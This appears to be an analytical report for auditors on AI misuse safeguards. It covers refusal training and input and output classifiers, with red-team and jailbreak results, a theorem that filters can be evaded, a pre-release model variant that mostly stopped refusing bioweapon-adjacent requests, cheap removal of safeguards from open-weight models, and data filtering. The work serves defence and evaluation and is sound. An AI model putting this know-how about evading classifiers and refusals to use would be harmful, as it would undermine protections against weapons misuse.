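Only about one in 4,200 blocked requests is hazardous, so a single block is very weak evidence against the sender. Suppose a stricter threshold would catch 99% of hazardous requests but wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones. It would stop four more hazardous requests a day and block 1.6 million more harmless ones, or 400,000 for each additional hazardous request stopped. A developer might accept that trade-off for pandemic weapons, but it would be absurd for most other harms.

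Now add refusal training that stops 90% of hazardous requests on its own. If the two filters fail independently, the number that gets through is:

100 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5 a day

If the classifier misses 5 hazardous requests a day and the model refuses most of them, about one gets answered every two days, or about 180 a year. But if the model answers every request that the classifier misses, its refusals add no protection, and about 1,800 get answered a year.

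The truth usually lies somewhere between. If a is the share of hazardous requests that refusals miss, b the share that the classifier misses, and r the correlation between their failures, then:

share missed by both = a × b + r × √[a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)]

With a = 0.10, b = 0.05 and a modest correlation of 0.3, about 2.5 requests a day get through, five times as many as if the failures were independent. Multiplying the two failure rates can therefore badly understate the residual risk.

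The two filters' failures are probably correlated. A developer may train both on similar examples, so a request unlike those examples may get past both. Attackers also strengthen the correlation by keeping only the prompts that get past the whole system. The 90% in the example might be realistic for people who simply ask, but probably isn't for people who have learned how to get around refusals.

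### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The best public evidence on how well these filters work comes from Anthropic. Its researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted content, such as household chemistry, and forbidden content, such as buying restricted chemicals. They had a model generate training examples from this list, then trained one classifier to check requests and another to check the answer as the main model wrote it, so the system could stop an answer partway through.

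Anthropic first invited 405 people to attack a prototype protected by classifiers, offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked across ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that about 183 people actively took part and spent roughly 4,700 hours (range 3,200 to 7,400). They submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. The testers did extract some harmful information, but many of their best scores came more from weaknesses in the automated grading than from beating the classifiers.

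The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, too much for a commercial product. The team then built a more practical version focused on chemical weapons and ran automated tests using attacks held out of the training data. This version blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38% of real conversations and needed 23.7% more computation to answer.

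The thousands of hours of attacks and the 0.38% describe different systems, though people often quote them together. The 0.38% comes from the practical version, which never faced the same human attackers. It is also an average over all traffic, equal to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase on chemistry questions, which matters more to a chemist than the average does.

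The team also added the filters one at a time and measured how often attacks from the human trial succeeded.

| Filters in place | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Refusal training | About 14% |
| Refusal training and a classifier on requests | 2% |
| Refusal training and classifiers on requests and answers | 0.5% |

Refusal training reduced successful attacks by only about an eighth, and the classifiers accounted for nearly all of the total reduction. These prompts came from people trying to get around refusals, which would probably have stopped more of the questions if they had been asked plainly. If refusals in the invented example stopped an eighth of hazardous requests instead of 90%, more than 4 a day would get through even with independent failures. The starting figure of 16% is low because testers often changed the questions so much that the answers no longer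 contained what the grader was looking for.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a successor that needs less computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions. The first is close to the 2025 design. The second reads each answer together with the request that prompted it. The third screens everything with a classifier that needs little computation, then checks whatever looks suspicious with a better one. The fourth, the production version, screens with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activity as it writes.

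| Version | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Attack attempts | Serious weaknesses found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer read together | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Production version, with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

A "serious weakness" here means an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of eight weapons questions. The fall in cost is impressive and easy to verify. At 100 million requests a day, a refusal rate of 0.05% would mean about 50,000 refusals, compared with 400,000 in the invented example.

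The gain in security is less certain than it appears from the table. At the older design's rate, testers would have found between three and four weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Testers also attacked the versions at different times and with different rewards. The claim that nobody found a jailbreak for all eight questions was also true of the two-stage version during the paid programme. However, according to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the programme did find such jailbreaks for that version, with considerable effort and automated tools. An auditor should therefore treat "no universal jailbreak found" as a result that depends on who searched and for how long.

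Cunningham and colleagues also measured how much a jailbreak can weaken a model's answers. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one kind of attack and to 49% under another. Because the two results differ so much, a better attack might lower the score less.

On past attack attempts, the probe's judgments agreed less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' judgments agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier therefore caught more attacks than combining two classifiers did, even though all of them were trained on similar data. This agreement is the correlation r from the invented example, measured between classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues didn't publish the correlation between classifiers and refusals, which is needed for the arithmetic.

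### What theory rules out

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that no general method can guarantee a filter that misses nothing harmful. Their main theorem concerns filters that read only the prompt. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

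The proof relies on the model having more computing power than the filter. It uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a fixed amount of computation to solve. A model that has time to solve the puzzle can act on its contents, while a filter that runs for less time can't tell that the puzzle contains anything.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist. Cryptographers generally believe this but haven't proved it.
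- The filter has much less computing time than the model.
- The filter's designers can query the model but can't see inside it.
- The model is one that Ball and colleagues constructed for the proof, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived.

They also prove versions that hold against much more powerful filters, but these assume that the model cooperates with the attacker. A separate theorem covers filters that read answers. For any model, there exist a modified model and a standard of harm such that no efficient filter can distinguish the modified model's harmful answers from the original model's answers. This theorem matters most when harm is hard to judge, as with a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. Specialists can usually recognise weapons instructions more easily.

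Ball and colleagues prove that some specially built models defeat every filter of a given kind. They defend these contrived examples by pointing out, fairly, that flaws in cryptography that looked artificial have led to real thefts, including one of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. But their conclusion that safety "cannot be achieved by designing filters external to the LLM internals" is stronger than what they proved. The theorems don't give a failure rate for Claude or GPT-5 mini, and they are compatible with a classifier that stops 95% or even 99.9% of attacks.

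Anthropic's newer design also falls partly outside the assumptions, because the probe reads the main model's internal activity. A small model can fall outside them too, if its filter is about as large as the model itself. Cunningham and colleagues built their main classifier from Claude Haiku 4.5, and a classifier of that size would no longer be much faster than a Haiku-sized model. Ball and colleagues anticipate this and ask who would then make sure the filter itself was safe. For an auditor, a more ordinary problem with such a large filter is its cost.

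### Whether a cheap model can afford its filters

Developers sell small models on price, but a classifier costs about the same to run whatever the size of the model, so it adds a larger share to a small model's cost. In Anthropic's 2025 test, classifiers added 23.7% to the running cost of a larger model. If a small model cost a third as much to run and answered the same requests at the same length, the same classifiers would add about 71%. The developer could use proportionally smaller classifiers, but Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes and found that the larger ones were consistently harder to beat.

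This would have been a strong reason to expect weaker filters on small models in 2025, but it is much weaker now. If the older design still added about 24% to the larger model's compute, the production version would add less than 1% to that model's compute and about 2.5% to the hypothetical small model's. The probe itself needs very little compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. In a month of real traffic, the probe passed only 5.5% of exchanges to the more compute-intensive classifier.

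Those results come from probes on two of Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models. Nobody has shown in the same detail that a probe works as well on a much smaller model, which may represent dangerous topics less clearly.

Cheaper models don't always get the same filters. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper option; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI treats all three as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. But the card names only Sol and Terra when it introduces new classifiers that read a model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer. It gives no reason for leaving out Luna. The reason may be cost, or Luna may have other protections, so an auditor should ask for a list of the filters on each model and not assume that a family shares them.

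The same card shows how the larger model's safeguards can depend on the smaller models' filters. Sol's hacking safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, but they also cause trouble for harmless users. OpenAI therefore lets people retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. This works well for harmless users, but it also gives attackers a second chance at the same question. Whether that helps them depends on what the smaller model knows and how reliably it refuses.

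### Whether smaller models refuse less reliably

Refusals do not always weaken as models get smaller. In some tests the smaller model did worse: NBC News's jailbreak worked on GPT-5 mini about half the time but never on GPT-5, and Haiku 5.5 resisted prompt injection less well than Opus 5.5. Other results show little difference or the opposite pattern.

OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models barely follow the pattern. In a test of prompt injection through search results and software tools, the mid-priced Terra resisted 94.6% of attacks, the most expensive model, Sol, 91.0%, and the cheapest, Luna, 89.7%.

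Google's Gemma 3 family runs clearly against it. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a test of safety, security and privacy, gives these rates of unsafe answers:

| Gemma 3 model | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.2% |
| 4 billion | 8.6% |
| 12 billion | 15.6% |
| 27 billion | 14.5% |

On manual inspection, the larger model often gave an ethical warning and then answered in full, while the smallest refused outright. The benchmark covers far more than weapons, and all the models came from one developer. Still, the results are enough to show that smaller models are not always less safe.

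Part of the small models' apparent safety may be inability. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) includes an automated check of 200 answers that graders had counted as not harmful, written in Chinese or Hindi by four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals, while 51.5% avoided the question because of the language or tried to answer but failed. A test that counts only harmful answers would have scored all 200 as safe, but the failed attempts might become hazardous answers once the developer improved the model's Chinese.

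These results suggest that safety training matters more than size. A developer that trains its small model's refusals as carefully as its flagship's can probably get similar results on ordinary requests, as Anthropic did with Haiku 4.5. An auditor comparing the two models should count failed attempts to answer separately from refusals.

### GPT-6.2 Astra with its classifiers off

In autumn 2026, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio found a serious gap in one filter, although the complete system appeared to have no flaws. OpenAI had given SecureBio early access to several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra, its new flagship, which shared the same underlying model but had different safeguards. One had its biological classifiers switched off, another had neither classifiers nor refusals, and others had the full protections that customers would get.

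SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether models will help get a dangerous order past DNA suppliers' checks. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every request, even with their classifiers off. The first GPT-6.2 variant without classifiers refused only 2.1% of requests. In some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, but SecureBio warned that someone could still apply that help to a dangerous order.

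The model was also good at the task. The variant without safeguards scored 69.8%, slightly below the 72.8% of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Because the model had almost stopped refusing a class of dangerous requests, OpenAI had only the classifiers left to block its answers.

Every variant with production safeguards refused every request throughout the assessment. An auditor who tested only the finished product would have seen only refusals and had no reason to investigate further.

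SecureBio received the models on 26 October and reported its first findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated variants on 6 November, and the one without classifiers refused every request in the test. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted both GPT-6.2 models' refusal boundaries after seeing "regressions in jailbreak resistance". Refusals that held in one generation had weakened in the next, so a developer has to retest them each time it trains a model.

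The gap harmed nobody, and the system worked as designed, since a second filter exists to catch what the first one misses. But SecureBio points out that a jailbreak can get past classifiers and that OpenAI can switch them off for trusted customers, which leaves only the refusals. If a developer had released weights that behaved like that early variant, the 2.1% would have described nearly all the protection against those requests.

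SecureBio's earlier work suggests that classifiers can add to the protection a model's own refusals provide. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. The best systems, which combined refusals with classifiers, refused more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. Over-refusal was less of a problem in SecureBio's tests than in LatchBio's. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that almost every model answered almost every harmless question, though the lowest score was 75%.

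Outside testers usually can't separate the layers. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* notes that, to someone using a commercial service, different safeguards all look like the same block. The developer has to provide the variants, and an auditor can ask for four:

| Filters switched on | What the test measures |
|---|---|
| None | What the model could do for an attacker |
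| Refusals only | What remains if someone defeats the classifiers, or the developer turns them off |
| Classifiers only | What remains if a jailbreak defeats the refusals |
| Refusals and classifiers | What ordinary users can get |

Running the same hazardous prompts through all four also shows whether the two filters miss the same prompts. Suppose refusals alone miss 100 prompts out of 1,000 and classifiers alone miss 50. If the failures are independent, about 5 prompts should appear on both lists. If 40 do, refusals also miss most of the prompts that classifiers miss, and the combined failure rate is eight times the product of their separate rates. The auditor should then read those 40 prompts to find what they have in common, because the developer's next round of training needs to cover it.

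## Testing an open-weight model with its safeguards removed

For a model that anyone can download, the variant with no filters matters most, because whoever runs the model decides whether to add a classifier and can remove refusal training almost as easily. RAND researchers found that removing the safeguards from several open-weight models was "pretty trivial and low-cost". According to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, a team led by the university and FAR.AI, a nonprofit AI security group, tested 21 open-weight models and got past the safety protections of all of them by modifying the models. Thousands of models with their safeguards removed are already on Hugging Face, so an attacker may not need to remove them.

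An auditor therefore has to assume that the refusals are gone, and measure the most dangerous ability that a competent attacker could get out of the weights. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimate this roughly by multiplying two shares:

effective dangerous capability = share of dangerous requests answered × share of test questions answered correctly

The test questions are harmless, multiple-choice, and cover subjects an attacker would need to know. Suppose a model answers 3% of dangerous requests and gets 80% of the test questions right. Multiplying the two gives a score of 0.024. If someone removes the model's refusals and it then answers 95% of dangerous requests, the score rises to 0.76, about 32 times as high, although the model has learned nothing new. How often the released version answers dangerous requests is therefore a very poor guide to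 its score once the refusals are removed.

An attacker can also train the model further in a dangerous subject or connect it to better tools. In worst-case fine-tuning, an auditor does the same to see how dangerous the model could become. The result depends heavily on how much skill, money and time the auditor assumes the attacker has.

### The design of OpenAI's gpt-oss study

OpenAI ran the best-documented test of this kind before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues made one version of gpt-oss-120b as capable as they could in biology and another as capable as they could in hacking. They left out a third danger OpenAI tracks, AI that speeds up AI research, because gpt-oss was far from the threshold and a little extra training seemed unlikely to close the gap. They did not modify the smaller gpt-oss-20b.

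The imagined attacker has technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. The attacker can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but can do a lot of further training on an existing one. This sounds more like a well-funded organisation than a lone amateur. The test is therefore cautious, because if such a group can't make the model dangerous enough to cross a threshold, most weaker attackers probably can't either.

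The study compared a modified gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had rated below High for both biology and hacking. If the modified gpt-oss scored lower than o3, it would presumably be below High too. For biology, the team used a version of o3 without refusals. To estimate marginal risk, the team also compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

The team modified gpt-oss but not the three open models it was compared with. Those models would probably have scored higher after the same treatment, so the study likely overstates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had. That is the safer error when a developer is judging its own release.

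### How the modified model scored

| Test | Modified gpt-oss-120b compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long questions on biological threats | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Lower | Clearly higher |
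| SecureBio's four biology tests, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Professional hacking challenges | 3 points lower | Not compared |
| Simulated attacks on a network | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such tests, concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available from open models, without significantly advancing the frontier.

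The biology conclusion depends mostly on tests of laboratory troubleshooting. On tacit knowledge, every model OpenAI tested beat the 80th-percentile expert's score of 63% and fell short only of the experts' pooled answers. But on ProtocolQA every model scored below the median expert's 42%, and on TroubleshootingBench none reached the 80th-percentile expert's 36.4%. This is evidence that the models lacked a skill an attacker would need, but it comes from two similar tests.

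The margin below High was also small. An open model about as capable as o3 was only slightly behind ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product that OpenAI had launched 19 days before gpt-oss and treated as High in biology.

Modification helped much less with hacking. The released gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly, misusing its tools and giving up too soon on promising approaches.

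An attacker can also keep trying. To estimate how much this would help, Wallace and colleagues adapted the usual formula for repeated attempts:

share of challenges solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, k is the number of attempts, and α measures how much each new attempt adds. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If α is below 1, the model tends to fail the same challenges again. With a 5% chance per attempt, the model would solve 99% of the challenges in 100 attempts if α is 1, but only 56% if α is 0.6.

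The team fitted this curve to its results and estimated that solving 75% of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts. That might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws on their own computer, but someone attacking a live system would probably attract attention long before succeeding.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to check the method as outside reviewers. METR (2025) published an account of the review, which shows how much an outsider could examine.

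METR saw an early draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from tests of a modified o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model that the team had used to try the method first. The reviewers could also question the researchers in a one-hour meeting. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days with data it could obtain.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA because it was the only one of the four biology tests OpenAI was then using on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. Scores on it might therefore determine whether a model counted as High.

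OpenAI made several changes after the review:

- It corrected ProtocolQA, an earlier version of which had overestimated performance, and ran every model on it again.
- It gave the modified model more practice at finding errors in laboratory procedures.
- It added TroubleshootingBench as a second test of finding errors.
- It spelled out its assumptions about the attacker, and separated failures due to refusal from failures due to lack of ability.

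These changes made the study noticeably better. The new test could have overturned the conclusion about biology but supported it. Across all three reviewers, OpenAI received 22 recommendations and acted on 11. By OpenAI's count, those 11 include nine of METR's 17, but METR's table lists eight as implemented. A request for clear criteria for High probably explains the difference, because METR considered it only partly met.

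That request exposed the biggest gap in the study, which is that outsiders can see that the modified gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not where the threshold for High was. OpenAI said it makes the decision through a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

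One reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds because the test covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI refused, saying removing it would leave a major gap. That decision was reasonable, but it shows how much depended on a few imperfect tests.

METR did not judge gpt-oss's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI had not asked it to assess whether the thresholds were right or to consider attackers with more resources than the study assumed. For example, METR describes a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could build on those weights without paying for the retraining.

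METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve its account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to an earlier draft, but METR says its conclusions did not change. An auditor can cite this review as evidence that independent experts improved the method, but not as an independent finding that gpt-oss was safe to release.

### Thinking Machines' Inkling models

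A second developer, Thinking Machines Lab, included its smaller model in its tests. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which the company published on 31 July 2026, describes its assessment of two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company ran its own tests on both, had four outside organisations probe for different kinds of harm, and ran a fine-tuning study to find the worst-case capabilities. FAR.AI handled the outside testing on weapons and hacking.

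The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It based this conclusion on all three kinds of testing together, not on the fine-tuning study alone. Like Meta's argument for Muse Glimmer, the conclusion covers only marginal risk, not how dangerous the model is in itself.

Thinking Machines recognised part of this problem. It called a finding that a model doesn't advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient", and considered whether Inkling's ability to process images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. OpenAI had noted that gpt-oss, which handles only text, is less useful in laboratory work that requires vision. Treating the two models as equivalent because they score similarly on written questions would miss that difference.

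### How such a test misleads

A worst-case test can show that a model reaches a certain level of ability, but it can't prove that nobody could raise that level further. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they used relatively small sets of specialist data and basic tools, so a better-equipped team might have made gpt-oss more capable.

Developers testing their own work may also give up too early. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the Waterloo finding, cites a review of defences meant to keep safeguards in place during further training. Researchers proposing these defences often reported that they withstood thousands or even tens of thousands of training steps, but the best lasted only several hundred when outsiders attacked them. A developer that needs a low score to release its model has a similar reason not to test it too hard.

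Removing a model's safeguards clumsily can damage the model and make it look harmless. Dombrowski and colleagues compared different ways of removing safeguards from the same models. One approach usually lowered scores on ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, while another barely changed them. Multiple-choice scores hardly showed the damage. Hossain and colleagues also found that some heavily altered models answered harmful requests but had lost much of their useful ability. An auditor should therefore test the modified model on a range of harmless tasks, including some that require written answers, and redo the modification if the model does much worse than the original.

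Plotting the score against the effort spent also helps. If the score is still climbing when the budget runs out, the auditor stopped too soon. OpenAI tried several other ways to improve gpt-oss's hacking, and none raised its score by more than four percentage points. This suggests the modified model was near the limit of what the team's methods could achieve, though others may have better methods.

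Better methods of removing safeguards will also arrive after the release, when nobody can recall the weights. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes experiments in which AI coding agents made it easier to get around the safeguards of Evo 2, a public AI model for biology. GovAI thinks the risk from Evo 2 is most likely low, because other public models already outperform it. But the experiments suggest an attacker may soon need less expertise than today's testers assume.

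Training costs may also fall. If the price of a given amount of training halved every year, work that costs $1 million today would cost $125,000 in three years. Many of gpt-oss's hacking failures came from poor use of tools and time, which better software around the model might partly fix without changing its weights. An audit report should state the test date and the tools used, and treat the result as out of date once much better tools appear.

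The comparison models can go out of date before the new model is released. When SecureBio tested gpt-oss, the strongest open-weight model available for comparison was DeepSeek R1-0528, and the modified gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out partway through OpenAI's assessment. OpenAI added them to its own tests and found them competitive with the modified gpt-oss. Its conclusion about marginal risk therefore changed within weeks because stronger open-weight models had come out.

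By the summer of 2026 those comparison models were old, and stronger open models such as GLM-5.2 had come out. An auditor who still compared a new release with Kimi K2 would make it look like a bigger advance than it was. Using o3 as a ceiling could also lead an auditor to understate the danger of a small model that stayed just below it, because the argument would rest mostly on one old safety judgment.

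Updating the comparison creates a different problem, because each release can look harmless next to the last one. If ten developers in turn each release an open model that scores 3 points above the best existing one, each may call the increase immaterial, but together they raise the score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this pattern and recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk. The auditor can do this by keeping at least one fixed standard, such as an expert's score.

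### Whether a smaller model is safer once stripped

Dombrowski and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on model size. They tested Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion, before and after removing safeguards. They measured knowledge by checking which of four answers each model assigned the highest probability, so refusals couldn't affect the result. They measured compliance with a separate set of dangerous questions, including 283 about biological weapons.

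With safeguards in place, most of the Llama models answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous questions. An audit of the released versions would have found roughly the same effective dangerous capability at every size. With safeguards removed, the models answered up to 95% of the questions, and the larger ones were clearly more dangerous. The Qwen models followed the same pattern.

Smaller models were less dangerous because they contained less knowledge, but the amount fell quite slowly as size decreased. On the biology questions, the 1-billion-parameter Llama scored about 55% and the 405-billion-parameter one about 85%. Correcting for lucky guesses lowers these scores to about 40% and 80%, so a model several hundred times as large contained only about twice as much knowledge. If the decline is even across sizes, each tenfold cut in parameters lowers the corrected score by about 16 percentage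 points.

These figures are rough because the study covers only two model families and its measure combines willingness to answer dangerous questions with knowledge shown on harmless ones. A model may answer the dangerous questions less well than the harmless ones, in which case the measure overstates its danger. Small models may also fall further behind on long, practical tasks than on multiple-choice questions.

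Small size does little to protect a model's refusals from being removed. All 21 models in Hossain and colleagues' main test had at most 8 billion parameters, and five were hardened versions of the same Llama model, made by other researchers. The team also tested models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters.

For gpt-oss-20b, an auditor has to infer the worst case from the larger model's results. This inference is fairly reliable because both models are open and the smaller one knows much less. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-oss-20b answered 6.7% correctly without web access, while gpt-oss-120b answered 16.8%. On HealthBench, which uses realistic conversations about health, the smaller model scored 42.5% and the larger one 57.6%. Web search would narrow the gap, so the difference in danger is probably smaller than one would expect from the SimpleQA scores.

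A small model is also cheaper to modify. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 processors, and gpt-oss-20b took slightly more than a tenth as many. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, training would have cost about $4.2 million for the large model and somewhat more than $400,000 for the small one. The attacker in OpenAI's study has at least $1 million, and so could spend about twice as much on modifying gpt-oss-20b as it cost to train. The low cost also makes the test more affordable for auditors, so skipping it is harder to excuse.

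Small size also offers less protection as training improves. In 2026, Muse Glimmer scored 86.5% on the same set of biology questions, slightly above the 405-billion-parameter Llama model from 2024. The two scores come from different testers, and strong models get similar scores on this test. Still, a model that runs on one graphics card has apparently caught up on this test with one more than 13 times its size in about two years.

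At any given time, the smaller of two similar models is usually less dangerous once its safeguards are removed, but an auditor can't assume that a new small model is safe because older ones were. Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach OpenAI's High threshold. Developers would then need new ways to release them safely, such as making them hard to train for dangerous tasks.

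## Removing dangerous knowledge from the model itself

Developers can make a released model harder to train for dangerous tasks by keeping hazardous documents out of its training text, so that an attacker has to teach it the subject from the beginning. Data filtering is the safety filter most likely to keep working after someone downloads the model, although in some experiments reversing it cost less than $100 in computing.

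### How a data-filtering pipeline works

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete pipeline in unusual detail. The team, mostly from AISI and the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, wanted a model that knew little of the biology relevant to weapons. They had to screen about 410 million web documents, plus another 89 million for a final training phase with more science.

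1. The team chose a target: 24,453 published papers on subjects close to weapons work. The papers are fairly harmless in themselves and serve as a stand-in for worse material.
2. A language model picked technical terms out of 15,231 of these papers, which produced a list of 6,178. Software searched every document for the terms and sent any document with two or more of them to the next stage. About 92% of the web documents passed without further review.
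3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, gave each flagged document a score from 0 to 1.
4. The team removed every document that scored above a threshold. It chose 0.0105, so slight suspicion was enough. In the final phase this removed about 5% of documents, while a threshold of 0.5 removed 2%.
5. The team trained models from scratch on the filtered text and an identical one on the unfiltered text.
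6. It tested them all on hazardous biology and on ordinary knowledge, since a filter that lowers both scores equally has only produced a worse model.

Screening everything took a day and a half on 80 processors, and building and running the filter used less than 1% of the computing that training needed. The word list is crude, though, and includes terms as ordinary as "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly". It caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a test set, but 56% of what it flagged was harmless. More than a third of the test set was hazardous, a far higher share than on the open web, where false alarms must have been even more common. If 1% of the 410 million web documents were hazardous, missing 2% of those would let about 82,000 through.

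### What Deep Ignorance found

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. For one model, the team removed every document the word list flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of the documents in the final phase of training. For another, the team filtered the web documents the same way, but in the final phase it kept flagged documents that the classifier labeled harmless.

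| Test (% correct) | No filter | Word list only | Word list, with classifier in final phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Hazardous biology, each answer judged separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

Guessing would score 25% on both hazard tests. Filtering removed 42% to 50% of the score above chance on the multiple-choice test, and most or all of it on the second test, where the model couldn't compare the options. The second test is probably the better measure, because comparing options can help a model guess. In the original question set, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and three language models all answered the same 32% of the questions correctly without seeing the question text. O'Brien and colleagues removed those questions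 from the multiple-choice test, but models may still be able to guess in other ways.

Filtering did little harm to general ability. The strictest filter lowered the average score by half a point. The other filter raised it by nearly two points, but almost all of the gain came from one reading test, so it is not good evidence that filtering improves a model.

The models in this experiment were weak. The team stopped at the point where the unfiltered model scored about 50% on the original hazard questions, while Muse Glimmer scores 86.5% on the same questions. The experiment doesn't show whether the filter would work as well on a model with that much knowledge.

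To test how long the effect lasted, the team trained the filtered models on the hazardous papers for about 10,000 steps (updates of the model's parameters), or 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Further training on harmless encyclopaedia articles did not change their hazard scores. This matters because most people who adapt an open model have no bad intentions.

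Ten thousand training steps is still not much. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) treat that as roughly enough to recover what the filter removed. They estimate that such a run would take about ten hours on a single high-end processor and cost about $50.

That price applies only if the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think the text could become the real obstacle, since their collection of papers and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. Their argument is reasonable, but the papers were already public. Much of the expense is in choosing which ones to use, and an attacker who has some training in biology or a good AI research assistant would need less help with that.

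The team also tried adding false information about the hazardous subjects to the training text. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' hazard scores, perhaps because even false documents made the models more familiar with the subjects' vocabulary.

### Filtering at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic ran a similar experiment at about the same time. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering lowered a medium-sized model's score on weapons-related questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. The reported 33% reduction counts only the score above the 25% expected from guessing, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Filtering caused no significant loss in general knowledge, writing, code, mathematics, or ordinary chemistry and biology. However, the unfiltered model did so poorly on the weapons questions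 that there was little knowledge to remove.

Chen and colleagues' work on classifiers is more useful to an auditor. They compared six classifiers on hazardous and harmless documents written by other models. The most accurate was Claude 3.5 Sonnet following written rules, but it was too expensive to run on everything, so they tried it as a second check after a much smaller classifier. The combination failed on real training text, and the model trained on the filtered text scored slightly higher on weapons questions. Chen and colleagues suspect that the artificial documents differed too much from real ones. A developer that reports its filter's accuracy only on artificial examples may therefore have a filter that doesn't work on real training text.

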